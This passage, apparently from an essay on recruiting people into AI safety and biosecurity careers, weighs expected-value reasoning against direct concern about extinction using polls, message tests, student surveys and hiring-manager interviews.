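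Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. When asked the same question about the whole world, these participants gave a median answer of 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who hadn't been asked about the city. Their priorities were still far from proportional to expected deaths. If they had been proportional, someone who required a 9.5% chance for eight billion people would have required a 76,000% chance for a million.

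Although people had lowered their own threshold for making extinction the top priority, thinking about the city made no difference to how they divided resources between extinction and five ordinary issues such as healthcare and education.

Teaching people the calculation had even less effect. About half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers then told them to use the method for the remaining questions. The trained group gave extinction no more priority than the untrained group did. Their median estimate of its probability was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so more of them concluded that it wasn't likely enough to come first.

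Fifteen minutes of training is too short to test the expected-value case fairly, and the training used examples such as a volcano, not Sagan's 500 trillion future people. Still, the result suggests that one lesson in arithmetic wouldn't be enough to make ordinary people agree with 80,000 Hours.

The priority scores seem unstable. On a scale from −3 (priority to the ordinary issues) to +3 (priority to extinction), untrained people averaged −0.7 in this experiment, while people who hadn't thought about the city averaged +0.5 in the city experiment two months earlier. Both groups were American and came from the same recruitment site, so the difference probably came from something about the questions.

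Participants also rated reasons extinction would be bad. The three they endorsed most strongly were the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress, and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. People who have never heard of longtermism can therefore hold a version of it, like the one Ord expresses when he talks about the generations that passed the world down to us.

### The words people like

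How the public responds to the word "longtermism" is a separate question. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, the research group that produced the CURVE reports, ran three pilot studies of public responses to the movement's terms. Donors on the funding site Manifund paid for the work, with additional funding from Open Philanthropy. In all three studies, people rated how much they liked each item from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal").

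The first study surveyed about 1,400 American adults on how much they liked movements that promote giving resources to various causes. Each cause had a mild description and a more provocative one, and each person saw one of the two. For AI, the mild version was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the provocative one mentioned human extinction. For pandemics, the mild version was about stronger health systems, and the provocative one was about man-made diseases that could destroy humanity.

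People generally liked the provocative versions less, but they liked pandemic preparedness about equally either way. Rethink Priorities thinks that, so soon after COVID-19, talk of a pandemic ending humanity may no longer have sounded alarmist. If so, a biosecurity recruiter can be blunter than one in AI safety.

In the second study, about 2,100 American adults saw either a term, a description without the term, or both.

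| Term | What the description said, in brief |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice |
| Effective giving; high impact giving | Using evidence and reason to decide where to donate |
| Existential risk reduction; global catastrophic risk reduction | Reducing threats to civilization such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology |
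| Existential security | Reducing such threats so that the risk is low and stays low |
| Global priorities research | Identifying humanity's most pressing issues and how to address them |
| Longtermism | Making it a key moral priority to improve a future that may be hundreds or thousands of years away |
| Positive action | Making the world better in whatever way suits you |

When participants saw only the names, "positive action", a deliberately bland term included for comparison, did well, as did the two terms for giving. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came just below them, "existential security" did relatively poorly, and "longtermism" did particularly badly. Most terms became more popular once participants could read what they meant, but longtermism still trailed, and participants chose it as their least favourite more often than any other term.

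The third study had about 1,200 British adults rate seven names, each with a description. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Pandemic preparedness scored about as high as the top two, and effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and action on climate change. If one randomly chosen person rated AI safety and another rated longtermism, AI safety would get the higher rating about 78% of the time.

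People didn't always want to hear more about the topics they liked. They were most interested in learning about global catastrophic risk and AI safety, and much less interested in pandemic preparedness, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about it.

These results support Nanda's and Alexander's advice, with some reservations. A score of 4.75 is above the midpoint, so the average Briton mildly liked longtermism. The description of longtermism was more abstract than the others and put the benefits hundreds or thousands of years away. Rethink Priorities warns against relying on one wording, and a description about great-grandchildren might have scored higher.

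### What MacAskill's messages showed

MacAskill had cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities when he replied to Alexander under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* in 2022. He thought they showed that longtermism and existential risk go down about equally well with the educated public, and that AI risk does worse. The three most successful messages made these points:

- The pandemic showed how much damage unforeseen events can do, so people must prepare for other risks to humanity's long-term future too.
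- Any given threat may be unlikely in a single year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are uncomfortably high.
- A good future matters for our children's children, and for the children of *their* children.

Another commenter objected that the first two are much more about risk than about longtermism, and suspected that even the third did well partly because it mentioned ensuring a good future. The commenter is right about the first two. The message about children and grandchildren is close to Nanda's appeal, since many of those children are already alive. The third does appeal to concern for people not yet born, but only a few generations ahead. None of the three mentions trillions of people or the settlement of space.

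MacAskill also reported that when people were asked how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last. Two years later, AI safety topped the British ratings. The questions and samples differed, and ChatGPT had come out in between, so nobody can say how much opinion changed. It would be unwise to treat either result as permanent.

Rethink Priorities also found some support for MacAskill's warning against guessing which messages will work. It invited people on a prediction market to bet on the results of six of its 2024 comparisons. The market got four wrong, and gave a 72% chance that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

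Averages also hide people with different reasons. A psychology professor commenting on Alexander's post pointed out that believers who expect an eternal afterlife may not find the end of the world so frightening. Another commenter thought Christians respond to the idea of stewardship, which means wisely using the abilities and opportunities God gave them. A Christian biologist could take the pandemic job for that reason, without fearing for her life or calculating expected value.

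### Extinction against jobs and children

Direct concern may have a stronger rival than longtermism in appeals to what the public already cares about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who might take action on AI risk, and the paper names no funder.

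In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, based on what would make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

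Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, the youngest group, which includes many potential recruits. It ranked last or second-last in most other demographic groups. The abstract overstates this result by describing existential risk as the weakest theme in every group.

The test made people choose between messages, so one theme had to come last even if every message would have persuaded them. These Americans found the messages about jobs more compelling than the ones about extinction, but a message about extinction may still persuade some people. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything, so it didn't measure whether the messages lead people to act. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

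Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

The claim about death needs the most caution. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes an attempt with Spanish participants to repeat a 2001 experiment on reminders of death. The attempt didn't reproduce the original result. The paper also reanalyses earlier research and concludes that it may have exaggerated the effects of such reminders.

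Personal experience is the more plausible explanation. It fits how readily Americans accepted dire descriptions of pandemics after COVID-19. Trippenbach and colleagues also show that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the big public warnings of 2023, while searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

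### Worry in the polls

Polls suggest people worry about losing control of AI nearly as much as about losing work to it. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are also concerned about loss of control. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could stir up political chaos.

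People who say they are concerned about AI may still not think about it much. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, points to a similar gap in a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities. About 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all. He also cites a YouGov poll in which 17% thought it very likely that AI will lead to human extinction and another 27% somewhat likely. All this polling dates from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't cover reactions to AI in 2026.

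Wilson thinks a little explanation can close the gap. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. Twenty were friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 for $125.71. They took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

This is weak evidence against the view that people can't engage with extinction. Wilson had no control group, and he asked people directly whether the text had affected them, which makes them more likely to say yes. He also didn't check whether they were still worried a week later. A story about gradually losing control did best of the four texts, but the differences could have been due to chance.

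Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to remember extinction. They hope anger over lost jobs or harm to children will lead governments to require safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this with environmental policy, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

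That plan may suit campaigning for regulation better than recruiting staff. A father who is angry about chatbots has a good reason to support mandatory testing, and the law helps him whatever his motive. If he joined a laboratory to protect children from chatbots, he might reasonably want to work on that rather than on controlling a superintelligence. A campaigner who fears extinction would also face JBentham's objection to persuading people with reasons that aren't one's own, unless he disclosed that fear.

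### From opinion to a career

People may agree that extinction is a serious danger but see no role for themselves in preventing it. Coleman and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk if they wanted to. Governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9, and typical individual citizens 3.0. Someone who thinks this way will expect her government to deal with pandemics and won't see why she should change jobs. Showing her what a person with her training could do about pandemics would probably help more than telling her again that one could kill her family.

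A message can also be unpopular and still recruit enough people. If a warning about extinction persuaded only one American in 100,000 to join the 1,000 or so people working on AI alignment and control, the field would gain 3,300 people and more than quadruple in size. A survey of 1,063 people would almost certainly include none of them.

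## Whom to recruit

A recruiter who needs only one American in 100,000 still has to decide where to look, and that depends partly on whether he plans to justify the career by expected value or by direct concern.

### Where each reason leads

To act on the expected-value case, people have to care enough about strangers, including some who may not be born for centuries, to change jobs for them. They also have to tolerate numerical comparisons between ways of helping, and be ready to leave a cause they love when another comes out ahead. Recruiters looking for such people might try a mathematics department or a philosophy society. They could begin with malaria nets, because a student who is struck by how much more some charities achieve than others may later accept a similar comparison between malaria and pandemics.

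An appeal to direct concern requires less of recruits than an appeal to expected value, because people don't have to be unusually altruistic to want their children to survive. They only have to find the danger credible and be able to do something about it, so recruiters can approach software engineers, civil servants who plan for emergencies, and public-health staff who track infections.

He could also recruit people straight into one field and leave out the larger argument. A security engineer might take a job protecting an AI company's models from theft because the problem is hard and the pay is good. David Nash, replying to Zabel, thought that more people are interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a general idea, especially senior people who already have careers in AI or biology. In his view, only a few specialists need to compare the risks. Zabel also wanted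 some recruiting of this kind, but suspected that newcomers would still benefit from a broader introduction, for instance to the difference between existential and global catastrophic risks.

A biology graduate might respond to a course on doing the most good, a talk about the next pandemic, or a job advertisement for someone who can sequence viruses in sewage.

### Putting existential risk first

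In 2023, Zabel proposed that recruiters put existential risk first. She imagined that the effective altruists working on it had woken up with no memory of how they came to that work. If they then learned that the dangers might be close, she doubted they would choose to recruit help by teaching effective altruism, then concern for the distant future, and only then the danger. Newcomers would have to accept far more than the work requires. She worried that recruiters were losing people who found the usual route too utilitarian or too abstract. She meant people who nod along to effective altruism and then do something they find more exciting, rather than those who reject it outright.

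She thought the older approach had made more sense a decade earlier, when the dangers looked distant and people needed unusual values to care about them. Since then, AI had visibly improved and more credible people had explained why it might be hard to control. COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could handle a pandemic badly. She also pointed out that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, so she expected them to help reduce existential risk too.

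Zabel suspected that her readers overrated the route they had taken into the field, both because it was their own and because they enjoyed the company of the people it attracted.

The strongest counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had entered the field because of existential risk alone. She added that this had seemed truer in 2022, when she wrote the memo, than in 2023. Effective altruism had supplied a surprisingly large fraction of the people doing valuable work.

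Nick Laing, another commenter, explained this by arguing that lasting movements, such as the campaign for civil rights, have a rich philosophy behind them. He expected that many people would agree with a bare warning about extinction but few would commit their lives to the cause. He may be right about movements, but hospitals and fire brigades keep people for decades without teaching them a philosophy, and much of the work in biosecurity is more like a hospital job than membership of a movement.

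### What students said

In 2022 researchers surveyed 938 students at New York University and measured two traits, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, that predict sympathy for effective altruism. Expansive altruism is a willingness to spend time or money on others, even distant people for whom one feels little. Effectiveness-focus is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when another option is more appealing. The students rated six statements for each trait on a scale from 1 to 7.

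Students' generosity was only weakly correlated (0.24) with how much they liked comparing good causes, so many had one trait without the other. Only 11.8% averaged 5 or more on both traits, and 1.7% averaged 6 or more. Among 226 effective altruists in an earlier study by the same team, the shares were 81% and 33%.

Recruiters who rely on expected value therefore have a small audience, but in 2022 they had reached little of it. Only 7.4% of the students could explain what effective altruism was. The researchers identified 83 students (8.8% of the sample) who scored at least 5 on both traits, agreed with a short introduction to effective altruism and wanted to learn more. Only 12 of them already knew what effective altruism was.

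The survey also gives a rough idea of how many students might respond to the danger itself. After reading a text that included Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century, 51% put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% or more. Almost half of those students still didn't agree that reducing existential risk should be among the world's most important problems. About 250 did agree, three times as many as the 83.

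The comparison is biased toward direct concern, because a student had to pass four tests to be counted among the 83 and only two to be counted among the 250. Nobody asked the 250 whether they were afraid for their families or for future generations. Students who scored high on expansive altruism were also somewhat more likely to accept the argument about existential risk, and some students belong to both groups.

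Very few in either group were close to changing career. About 43% of all the students said they could imagine choosing a career to do the most good possible, and 27% said they wanted a newsletter about effective altruism. When the researchers gave them the link, 2.3% of the sample clicked on it, and at most two people signed up. The students were most interested in careers fighting extreme poverty and least interested in AI safety, though they answered before ChatGPT came out.

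### What people in the field said

Some surveys cover people who did change career. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes about 200 people whom Open Philanthropy surveyed, most of them working on longtermist projects or interested in doing so. About 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. They had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20.

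Respondents named 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Peter Singer and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among their strongest influences. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to all groups.

These results provide little evidence about the kind of person who *could* do the work. Open Philanthropy had invited mainly people whom its staff and advisers knew and expected to have valuable careers. These people were much more involved in effective altruism than respondents to a larger, open survey that year. Rose warned that most of the answers were success stories, with little about people who started on this path and left it, or who might have started in other circumstances.

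The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). (Capacity building means recruiting, training and supporting people to work on a problem.) In the survey, 329 people named the four strongest influences on their careers without a list to choose from. A university group was mentioned by 25%, 80,000 Hours by 20% and effective-altruism conferences by 12%. Only 2% mentioned the forerunner of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

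Bergal cautions that her team found some of the respondents through the very organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. Her impression is that many more people doing important AI safety work came through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

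She also collected individual accounts, including one from Neel Nanda. Although he had urged recruiters to lead with the danger, he came to AI safety through effective altruism. He discovered the movement at 14 and joined the Cambridge group as a student, but he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain and put him in touch with people already working on AI safety.

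### Counting only the roads people took

None of these surveys can show which way of recruiting works best. Suppose organisers run 90 courses on effective altruism and 10 on the dangers of AI, and each course produces two recruits. A survey will find that 90% of recruits came through effective altruism, even though both kinds of course worked equally well. If each AI course had produced four recruits, the survey would still find that 82% came through effective altruism, even though the AI courses worked twice as well.

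A weakness of Zabel's counterargument is that, by her account, people like her had mainly used effective-altruist ideas when they discussed existential risk with outsiders for most of the previous decade. It would be surprising if many people had come to the field through other arguments when hardly anyone was making them.

The 2020 survey provides slight evidence that people can arrive without a strong local group. Allowing for university size, undergraduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were about twice as likely to be among the respondents as those from Oxford or Cambridge, even though Rose named MIT as a place where the student group might have achieved far more. However, only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and they may have found the same ideas online.

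Laing suggested starting a group against existential risk that doesn't draw on effective altruists and seeing how it does. A better test would use 20 similar universities. Organisers could start effective altruism groups at ten of them, chosen at random, and existential risk groups at the other ten, with equal budgets, then count how many members work in the field five years later. Even that might not settle the question, because a difference of 40 recruits to 30 could easily be luck.

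### What the organisations did

Recruiters and funders changed their approach without waiting for such a test. Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Community Growth team, which Zabel led when she wrote her memo, is now the capacity-building team in the half of Coefficient Giving that deals with global catastrophic risks. According to Bergal, it has 11 staff, works mostly on AI and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It supports MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, but also 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. This mixture is close to what Zabel proposed.

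80,000 Hours went further in 2025 when it decided to concentrate on AGI. It reached that decision by comparing causes, but readers who now come to it for advice about AI don't need to repeat the comparison.

Students have made a similar move. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, the university had no formal AI safety group, only seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works on alignment at OpenAI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what employers in the field need, credits university AI safety groups with attracting large numbers of promising young people. Kairos, an organisation that supports such groups, had only three employees until shortly before the review appeared.

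Adam Kaufman, a member of the Harvard group, had believed since he was young that superintelligence would be frightening, but he assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group, made most of his close friends there and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He told Bergal that he probably wouldn't have considered the work seriously without a community of clever people planning to do it. His story supports Laing's point that a warning isn't enough, but the other thing he needed was company, which a group can offer without teaching anyone population ethics.

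Nobody can tell how much these changes achieved. ChatGPT came out at about the same time and made AI much more familiar, so more people might have come directly to AI safety even if the organisations had changed nothing.

Bergal thinks recruiting is still undervalued. Someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles what she achieves in her own career. The argument fails if the friend would have joined anyway, and it also has to allow for what the friend would otherwise have done. One reader of Bergal's post asked why a person with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should work on AI, and had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressured into it whatever their background. Another replied that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both can be right, and a recruiter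 who believes in expected value has a particular duty to count what people give up.

### Which jobs require shared values

A recruiter also needs to know what employers are short of. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each supervisor can look after only a few people, so organisations turn away promising juniors and hire those who can work almost alone. Employers wanted people with research taste, the ability to pick a promising project and see when to drop it.

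Recruiting another enthusiastic student does little to relieve this shortage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone who has managed a laboratory for 20 years would be more useful, but student societies are unlikely to reach her. This favours appealing to direct concern, or approaching her about a specific job, over slowly introducing her to moral philosophy.

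Policy work has a similar gap. MATS Research's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. People mostly learn these things by working in government. Building safety measures into AI companies' products requires senior software engineers, whom the companies tend to choose from their existing staff. The companies also need people with information security skills, which nearly half of their vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board required in an analysis that the review cites.

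None of these skills depends on caring about people in the far future. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community. They find this harder for programme management and hiring roles, where sensible decisions require an understanding of the field. They want a head of operations with both experience and commitment, but according to the review they mostly find committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission.

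Values matter most in grantmaking. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects receive philanthropic money, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One grantmaker told the review's author that it is usually better to hire a young person with the right values and let her learn than to hire an experienced outsider. The grantmaker had also started young, which may have biased the advice, but there is a good reason for it. Nobody can check a grant's effect on extinction risk at the end of the year the way a manager can check an accountant's books each month, so a funder has to trust the grantmaker's aims as well as her competence.

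Employers who ask for shared values may also really want someone who believes the danger is real, understands the field, cares about strangers, or has read the same blogs as the interviewer. Having read the same blogs is useless as a qualification, but it is easy to mistake for the others. The review claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A reader called this astounding and pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone is about 130 years old and has around four million members. Similarly, a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees are too rigid, although public-health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information.

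These accounts concern AI safety. Biosecurity can probably rely even less on shared philosophy, because epidemiologists, ventilation engineers and vaccine scientists already belong to professions with their own training and standards.

### Keeping people

Laing's worry about commitment is partly about who stays. MATS says 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The figure doesn't separate those who joined out of fear from those who came through effective altruism, and according to the review, less prestigious programmes may do worse.

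A programme with high retention doesn't always add many people to the field. Suppose one programme admits 100 students who are already committed. Eighty of them enter the field, but 70 would have done so anyway, so the programme has added ten. Another programme admits 100 experienced engineers who have barely thought about AI risk. Only 30 enter the field, but just two would have done so otherwise, so the programme has added 28. A recruiter who judged the programmes by retention would favour the first, even though the second added more people.

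How each reason affects burnout is mostly guesswork. A mother who works on AI because she fears for her children can't easily forget about it when she goes home, and every alarming news story makes it harder. Someone who takes expected value literally will find it hard to go on holiday, because if a career of 80,000 hours saves 800 people, as in the worked example, every 100 hours of rest means one fewer life saved in expectation. Kaufman said that without the Harvard group he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do. Employers may prevent more burnout by offering good company and reasonable hours than by selecting people for the right motive.

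People who think in terms of expected value have an advantage when priorities change. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, then to AI after reading Ord's book *The Precipice*. He says his university's effective-altruism group introduced him to comparing problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Jelle Donders feared that a group without this habit could become dogmatic. But this flexibility can also be a nuisance to an employer. An engineer who is always looking for the most important problem may abandon a half-built monitoring system when she finds a more important problem, while a colleague who simply wants to stop pandemics would finish it.

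The field may also suffer if its members are too alike. Most respondents to the 2020 survey came from a handful of universities and had studied technical subjects, and people with similar training can easily overlook the same things. Recruiting through direct concern would reach a wider range of people, but employers could still hire from a narrow group. MATS Research found that employers rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust, which favours people who already have connections in the field. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* added that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants elsewhere are for technical people.

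On the other side, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that efforts to get people with scope-sensitive beliefs to think hard about transformative AI have gone quite well. Bergal agrees about the overall record, but a recruit can be sincerely devoted to expected value and still be disastrous. The substantial harms Bergal counts include the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was a prominent effective altruist before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

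### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Training people in AI safety could add to the danger it is supposed to reduce. Someone who learns how large models work can use that knowledge to make them safer or more capable, and companies pay well for both.

Interest in the work is the motive least likely to stop a recruit from moving to a team that makes models more powerful. A mathematician who joined because the problems were beautiful might move if that team had another beautiful problem. A frightened parent has an obvious reason to refuse such a job, though she might accept if she came to believe that her company was more careful than its rivals. Someone who calculates expected value could also accept, by giving a small chance of influence at a leading company a very high value.

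On the MATS figure, even if all of the other 20% had gone to work on making AI more powerful, which is very unlikely, each would have had to do four times as much harm as each safety worker did good to cancel the benefit. But this calculation overstates the benefit of MATS if many of the 80% would have worked on safety anyway. It also assumes that every safety job is beneficial. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one participant hoped that recent recruitment would send few new employees to the AI companies, and called that "a plus not a minus". Bergal lists Anthropic's safety teams among the places where people do AI safety work. Recruiters who disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies are beneficial will also disagree about whether a placement there is a success, whatever the person's reason for applying.

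In biosecurity, a scientist who studies how viruses become more dangerous could help design a vaccine or publish something that a terrorist could use. Her employer needs to know that she takes the danger seriously and follows the rules, which depends more on her care and honesty than on her moral theory.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each reason matters in different jobs, for someone who already has the necessary skills.

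| Role | Interest in the work or a good salary | Direct concern about the danger | Comparing causes by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant or lawyer | Enough | Welcome | Unnecessary |
| Engineer for wastewater monitoring | Enough | Helpful for staying with the project | Unnecessary |
| Information-security specialist | Enough if she is trustworthy | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| Scientist who handles dangerous pathogens | Not enough | Important | Unnecessary |
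| Government adviser on AI or pandemics | Rarely enough | Important | Useful for setting budgets |
| AI safety researcher under supervision | Often enough | Helpful | Optional |
| Research lead who chooses the projects | Not enough | Important | Useful |
| Manager of a training programme | Not enough | Important | Useful, especially for judging whom the programme really adds |
| Grantmaker within one field | Not enough | Important | Important |
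| Funder who divides money between causes | Not enough | Not enough by itself | Essential |
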